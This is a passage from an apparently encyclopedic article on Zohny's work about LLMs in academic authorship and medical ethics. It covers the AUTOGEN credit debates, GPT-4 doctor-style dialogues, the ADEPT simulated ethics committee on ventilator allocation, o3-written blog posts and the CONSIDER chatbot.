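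Resnik and Hosseini feared a flood of papers that repackage old ideas or develop bad ones. In response, the team again relied on careful editing, and noted that Resnik and Hosseini had mostly objected to "widespread and indiscriminate" use. Judging by the submissions that Schuklenk describes, some use now fits that description. Co-creation guides only scholars who are conscientious enough to follow it, so it does not restrain such use.

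Nyholm questioned the word "enhancement". He observed that when other philosophers write in the style of Saul Kripke, nobody says they have enhanced Kripke's work. He argued that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be a "digital twin" that should be treated as a co-author, not a means of improving the scholar. The welfarist account of enhancement that Zohny had defended also supports this view, since AUTOGEN is not a state of anyone's body or mind. McMillan was more willing to give the person credit. He suggested that if the writer Jorge Luis Borges had trained an LLM and been happy for it to continue after his death, the resulting works might count as his.

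The team proposed giving people credit in proportion to how much and how well they contribute. They made an exception for scholars with impairments, who could claim the work even if the model did most of it. They also reported early results from surveys in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants gave users more credit for a useful text produced with a personalized LLM than with a generic one, often because the personalized model reflected the user's past effort. They blamed users heavily for a harmful text with either kind of model.

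Zohny then wrote a second editorial, *Generative AI and medical ethics* (2024), with Porsdam Mann, Earp and McMillan, who had all taken part in this debate. They wrote that discussion had moved on from whether to allow LLMs in settings such as work or school to the criteria for using them well. They considered a general ban neither possible nor desirable, and concluded that people must learn to live with LLMs while identifying and reducing the risks. The difficulty of detecting AI text supports the claim that a ban is impossible, but it doesn't show that a ban is undesirable, because a practice can be hard to stop and still be harmful. The case against the desirability of a ban depends on benefits such as those Zohny had listed in 2023.

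### Who counts as the author

Co-creation leaves open how little a person can do and still be an author. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Savulescu and Earp but not Zohny, considered an extreme case in *Authorship Without Writing* (2025). Professor Smith gives a postdoc a thesis, a rough structure and some references, criticises the draft, approves the revised version and signs it as senior author. Professor Jones does exactly the same with an LLM.

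The widely accepted criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) require authors to contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the text or review it critically, approve the final version and take responsibility for its accuracy. Smith meets all four conditions without writing any of the text, so Jones does too. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that journals should either accept Jones as an author or change the criteria, which would probably also exclude many human researchers from authorship.

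If a reader challenges a sentence in Smith's paper, the postdoc can explain why it is there, but nobody can do that for Jones's paper unless Jones has worked out the reason herself. Hurshman and colleagues largely accept this and say that Jones therefore has more checking to do, which may make her more of an author than Smith. The field also matters, because in philosophy the argument on the page is most of the contribution, and someone who supplies a thesis and a rough structure has left much of it undone. Hurshman and colleagues acknowledge that in law each author is expected to have written some of the text. Kerr, in *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship*, described a memo that Claude had written for him as "not even my work product, but Claude's work product", though he then asked whether he might still be its author.

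Earp has since gone further, previewing an argument for sometimes listing LLMs as junior authors in a conference talk, *Doing ethics with AI* (2025). Under present rules Jones appears as sole author, while Smith, who did the same work, has to share the credit with a postdoc. Publishers refuse to list LLMs because software cannot be accountable, but Earp finds that reason unconvincing. According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), the ICMJE's 2026 rules still prohibit AI authors but permit AI help with writing if authors disclose it. Since the unfairness is to Smith and not to the LLM, a clear statement of who did what would seem to remedy it without making software an author.

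Scholars also disagree about how much authors should disclose. Loi (2025) reports in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* now asks authors to declare whether they made no, limited or substantial use of generative AI. Loi considers the AUTOGEN team's requirement of a substantial human contribution too contested to serve as a general standard, and wants authors to publish detailed records of how they worked so that readers can apply their own standards. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), by contrast, Hosseini and his co-authors abandoned their earlier support for compulsory disclosure, partly because it could prejudice reviewers against people who are not native speakers of English.

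In a 2026 editorial, Earp, Porsdam Mann and two colleagues suggested that some papers may have no author in the traditional sense, because neither the person nor the AI meets the criteria. Schuklenk calls this a pseudo-problem. He argues that journals need only a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and references and faces sanctions if they are false. That would deal with fabricated sources, a more urgent problem for editors than defining authorship. He leaves credit to funders and to hiring and promotion committees, but they usually see only the finished paper and are no better placed than editors to find out who wrote it.

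## Experiments with AI doctors and simulated ethics panels, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Zohny began testing LLMs on the work of doctors and ethics committees. The first experiment grew out of his 2024 paper on psychiatry, which suggested asking patients at the outset how much persuasion they were willing to hear. Patients may not know what they want from a doctor, and doctors may lack the time or skill to adapt their manner to each patient. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) proposed that an LLM could help with both problems.

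His co-authors were Jemima Allen, Dominic Wilkinson and Savulescu. Allen first studied the use of LLMs in informed consent as a visiting medical student at Oxford and has since completed a PhD on the subject, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Wilkinson is the institute's deputy director. The paper partly responded to a worry about "machine paternalism" that Savulescu and others had raised. They had objected that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, although some patients care more about quality of life.

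### Four styles of doctor

In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the relationship between doctor and patient. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best and steers the patient towards it. An informative doctor supplies the facts and lets the patient choose. An interpretive doctor also helps patients work out what they value. A deliberative doctor also argues, as a friend or teacher might, that some health-related values are worthier than others, though the patient still decides. The deliberative model resembles the "normative dialogue" of Zohny's 2024 paper.

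The team took a case from the Emanuels' article, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5 cm breast tumour likely to respond to hormone therapy. For each of the four models, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the case and a description of the model, and asked it to write a conversation between the woman and a doctor who followed that model.

The paternalistic doctor told her the best course was a mastectomy followed by hormone therapy. It mentioned a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a margin around it, but called mastectomy more definitive and urged her not to delay. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most in her life. She said that she had recently divorced, that her children came first and that she needed to keep working as a legal aide. They settled on surgery and hormone therapy, with radiation if it would not disrupt her life too much, and agreed to avoid chemotherapy if possible.

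The deliberative doctor recommended a lumpectomy with radiation and hormone therapy, so two of the doctors recommended different operations for the same tumour. A patient who chooses a doctor's style of speaking may unknowingly make one treatment more likely, but there was only one dialogue in each style, so the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 also seems to have left out the main feature of the deliberative model, even though it was in the prompt. In this model, unlike the interpretive one, the doctor argues that some values are worthier than others. In the published excerpts, the doctor only asks which values "resonate" with the patient and recommends a treatment to match.

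The team checked the dialogues for the features the Emanuels had described, but the prompts already contained those descriptions. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so the doctor never had to deal with a real person who was frightened, confused or uncooperative. Zohny and his co-authors acknowledged that they had used one case and no real patients, and that an LLM's answers to the same prompt vary. In *The doctor will speak as you prefer?*, a blog post about the paper, Zohny, Allen and colleagues added that they had not formally assessed the outputs.

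They also built a custom chatbot for each of the four models, and anyone can question them. The Uehiro Oxford Institute links to the chatbots on its page *Which AI Doctor Would You Like to See?* and warns visitors not to use them for medical advice. Other chatbots depart from the Emanuels' scheme. One plays devil's advocate, on the theory that people may accept a challenge from a machine that they would resent from a doctor. Another, the "Philosophical Health Guide", asks whether to consider only the patient's medical interests or their well-being more broadly, then uses the patient's own idea of well-being to discuss treatments. This applies the welfarist approach that Zohny had defended since his doctorate.

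### Choice and persuasion

The paper's main ethical argument is that autonomy gives patients a reason to want a choice of communication style. At present they mostly get whatever style their doctor has. An LLM that offered a choice would increase their autonomy "at least in that regard".

A patient who chooses the paternalistic doctor may end up knowing less about her options. Her decision to defer to an expert can be autonomous, but only if she understands what she is giving up. The team built another chatbot, the "Medical Communication Style Instructor", to explain these trade-offs.

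They gave most attention to two risks. One is that patients will choose a style that confirms their biases. Someone with a mistaken belief about a treatment might prefer the informative doctor, and the LLM might answer questions without challenging the mistake, which a human doctor with the same style might notice. The other is that a hesitant patient might choose a more directive style and become even more inclined to defer. They acknowledged that the present lottery offers some protection, since patients meet doctors with different styles, but thought it unfair, especially to people who find medical information hard to follow. They hoped the instructor chatbot would help. A simpler safeguard would be to have every chatbot correct factual errors, whatever its style, because a patient left with a false belief has not been informed.

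The other risk is that persuasion will turn into manipulation. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was given personal details about the people it debated. It reports that GPT-4 raised the likelihood of their changing their minds by 87% compared with a human debater who had the same details. The size of this effect depends on whether "likelihood" means odds or probability. Experiments of this kind often report odds, and an 87% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 65%, while the same increase in probability would raise it to about 94%.

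In a second study that the paper cites, GPT-4 argued people out of conspiracy theories, with lasting effects. The two studies show that an LLM can change minds, for good or ill, but they don't show how often it does so by unfair means. Zohny and his co-authors said it was unclear whether an LLM instructed to persuade would present facts selectively. They suggested warnings, a conversation with a human clinician, or a second LLM to monitor the first for manipulation. Their own dialogues provide little evidence about this risk, since the deliberative doctor barely tried to change the patient's values.

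In the blog post, the authors complained that AI ethics is often too quick to raise concerns before anyone has data on what happens when people use a tool, and admitted that they had speculated anyway. Zohny had made a similar point during the Covid-19 pandemic, when he wrote that nearly all of its hard ethical questions, including who should get a ventilator when supplies run out, depended more on missing data than on moral theories. His next experiment took up the ventilator question but kept the scenario fixed and varied the theories.

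### A simulated ethics committee

Hospital ethics committees can be slow and keep poor records. Each case usually goes to a single committee, so nobody learns what different members would have said. Zohny's sole-authored paper *Simulating Ethics* (2025) introduced ADEPT (the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), a program that puts the same dilemma to several simulated committees.

Each member is a persona, a role that an LLM is instructed to play. A text file sets out the persona's central principle, the questions it asks, how it reaches decisions, its debating style and the moves it must avoid. Another file contains the dilemma and a fixed list of policies. ADEPT combines these files into prompts for OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest models available, which plays every persona. The personas make opening statements, rebut one another and then vote in secret, giving their reasons.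 ADEPT includes the earlier parts of the debate in each prompt and stores every prompt, reply and vote for later inspection. Zohny used a second LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a first analysis of the transcripts, then checked that analysis against them.

In the test case, an English health authority expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32. The personas had to choose one of four policies:

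- **Reassessment:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user deteriorates too far.
- **Tie-break lottery:** rank patients by the same survival score and, if several tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
- **No withdrawal:** allocate ventilators once, by the same score, and never take one from a patient whom it still helps.
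- **Essential workers:** follow the reassessment policy but add a point to the scores of health and infrastructure workers.

Zohny ran the debate with two panels of six. Four personas sat on both, and two seats changed.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
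| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Reassessment | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Tie-break lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | not a member |
| Care ethicist (stresses relationships) | Tie-break lottery | not a member |
| Deontologist (judges by duties) | not a member | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | not a member | Tie-break lottery |

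The lottery won both times by four votes to two. On the first panel, the Catholic bioethicist argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another makes the first patient's death a means to an end. The care ethicist feared that the practice would destroy families' trust, and the disability-rights advocate feared that disabled patients who recover slowly would lose their ventilators. The nurse and the consequentialist replied that reassessment would save more lives.

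On the second panel, the legal adviser said that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. The consequentialist now treated lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust as reasons against reassessment. The deontologist rejected even the lottery, arguing that extra tickets for some groups deny people equal respect.

### Did membership change the outcome?

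The paper's abstract says that the perspectives on a panel "can materially change the outcome", but in this test they changed neither the winning policy nor its margin. It also says that four continuing personas changed their final positions, but the votes show that only three did. *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's blog post about ADEPT for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, makes a narrower claim, that swapping two personas reshapes the arguments and alliances even when the chosen policy stays the same.

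The vote counts support the stronger claim better than the winning policy alone does. Reassessment received two votes from the first panel and none from the second, so opposition to moving ventilators between patients grew from four members to all six.

However, this assumes that a vote for the lottery was a vote against withdrawal, and the lottery policy's wording does not mention withdrawal. Zohny and most of the personas took the policy to rule out withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to benefit another, but the second panel's virtue ethicist held that only the no-withdrawal policy guaranteed this would not happen. The winning policy was therefore ambiguous on the issue that most divided the panels.

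A more serious problem is that Zohny reported only one debate for each panel. He set o3 to give somewhat varied answers, so the same panel might vote differently if it met again. Suppose that each of the four continuing personas was equally likely to vote for either of two policies, whoever else was present. At least three of them would switch votes between two debates about 31% of the time. Running each panel many times would show how much the personas' votes actually vary. Zohny acknowledged that two debates were too few to assess how consistent the results are.

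Even if the switches were real, the experiment could not show what caused them. Zohny writes in his blog post that the nurse changed sides after the legal adviser explained the consequences of withdrawal. But the nurse's reasons quoted in the paper concern the bond with the patient and the danger of removing a ventilator too early, not the law. Two personas also left when two others joined, so the change could equally be due to the departures or to the newcomers' arguments.

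When the consequentialist persona switched positions, it changed its estimate of the facts as well as the weight it gave to trust and lawsuits. On the first panel, it estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than policies without it. On the second, it estimated that choosing the lottery over reassessment would lose less than 2% of survivors, or about one person at most if there are 58 patients. Zohny himself called its reasoning "adaptively convenient". The persona had no data for either estimate, and that mattered here, much as he had written about missing data during the pandemic.

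Because o3 played every persona, six votes are also less independent than six people's votes would be. Zohny accepted that both panels may have chosen the lottery because the model itself leans towards policies that seem fair or uncontroversial. Repeating the debates with o3 would not remove such a bias, but using different LLMs for different personas might reveal it.

Zohny presented ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning that should not replace human judgement, and suggested using it to teach ethics or to find objections to a draft policy. A single transcript can be enough for those purposes, because an overlooked objection is worth considering even if the model would rarely raise it. Someone still has to check the facts, since the care ethicist persona gave inaccurate citations, and a hospital board would need a lawyer to confirm the legal adviser persona's claims. Zohny wanted later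 versions to search for evidence, let personas amend the policies and include human members. He also proposed that experts review the personas, since a crude version of a disability-rights advocate could mislead a committee into thinking it had heard that side.

### Blog posts by an LLM

Zohny also tested LLMs as writers for the Uehiro Oxford Institute's Practical Ethics blog. In *Bridging the Gaps* (2025), he used Claude to pick out the empirical claims and policy implications in a paper he had co-written. *Dire Wolves and Deep Prompts* describes his trial of Gemini 2.5 on the ethics of bringing back extinct species. From June to August 2025, he published four posts that o3 had written, with his own short commentaries.

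For each post, o3 received the same instruction to choose a recent news story and analyse its ethics. It wrote about a test for miscarriage risk, the European Union's code of practice for AI, age checks on websites and facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival. Zohny left the text unedited. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's introduction to the series, *Practically Prompted* (2025), says a fixed method would make it possible to track LLMs' progress, but all four posts came from the same model.

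The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Practically Prompted* project page, which names Zohny as project lead, says that o3 chose morally important stories and summarised them quickly. It criticises the posts for giving no references for their ethical arguments and for relying on neat three-part frameworks without saying why they suited the case. It also raises the question of whether readers come to such writing for the argument or for a particular person's view.

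The project page says that o3 "kept the facts straight", but *Practically Prompted #2*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post on the EU code, wrongly says that the European Commission had just released a draft. The Commission had published the final code, as Jahangir (2025) reported the day before in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. In his commentary, Zohny said that o3's account was accurate as far as he could tell. He found its three conditions for a legitimate voluntary code thoughtful, but warned that he lacked the expertise to rule out "sophisticated nonsense". The missed error supports his warning. Human review of an LLM's work is a weak safeguard when the reviewer doesn't know the subject, and this matters more for a medical chatbot than for a blog.

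The post's recommendations on regulation came from o3, so they are not evidence of Zohny's own position. None of the titles on Zohny's list of posts concerns AI risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He does describe a danger to public debate in his post on ADEPT. LLMs can produce a polished report in favour of almost any half-sensible position, and he thought this could paralyse decisions instead of clarifying them.

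### Later work at Oxford

In November 2025 Zohny and Crisp hosted a workshop with Akita International University in Japan on whether LLMs can reliably carry out reflective equilibrium. In this method, a philosopher compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises both until they fit together. An LLM would have to do more here than in ADEPT, because ADEPT's personas argue from principles fixed in advance in their files.

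The institute's annual report also records that Zohny joined a university committee on generative AI in research and helped develop its policy. He appeared as a witness on the BBC radio programme *The Moral Maze* to discuss privacy and the British government's plans for digital identity cards.

Some of Zohny's colleagues have since built a related tool without him. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a chatbot that argues with its user about subjects such as abortion or immigration. Two of the paper's authors, Singh and Lyreskog, wrote the 2023 paper on mental integrity with Zohny and Savulescu, and two others work at the institute.

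CONSIDER first asks users for their view and their reasons, and has them confirm or correct its summary. Before the argument starts, a separate LLM agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, so that the opponent does not drift towards the user's position. The aim is to help users understand their own values, whether or not they change their minds. This could address the risk that patients will choose an AI doctor who confirms their biases, because users do not have to ask for the disagreement.

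Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and the paper lists risks that emerged from their discussion. Two of these also apply to Zohny's systems. Users may adopt the software's wording of their values as their own, as a patient might when her interpretive doctor sums up what she cares about. An LLM may also appear pluralistic while drawing on a narrow range of moral views, as ADEPT might with o3 in all six seats. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER improves users' understanding, and they want controlled experiments and longer studies to find out.
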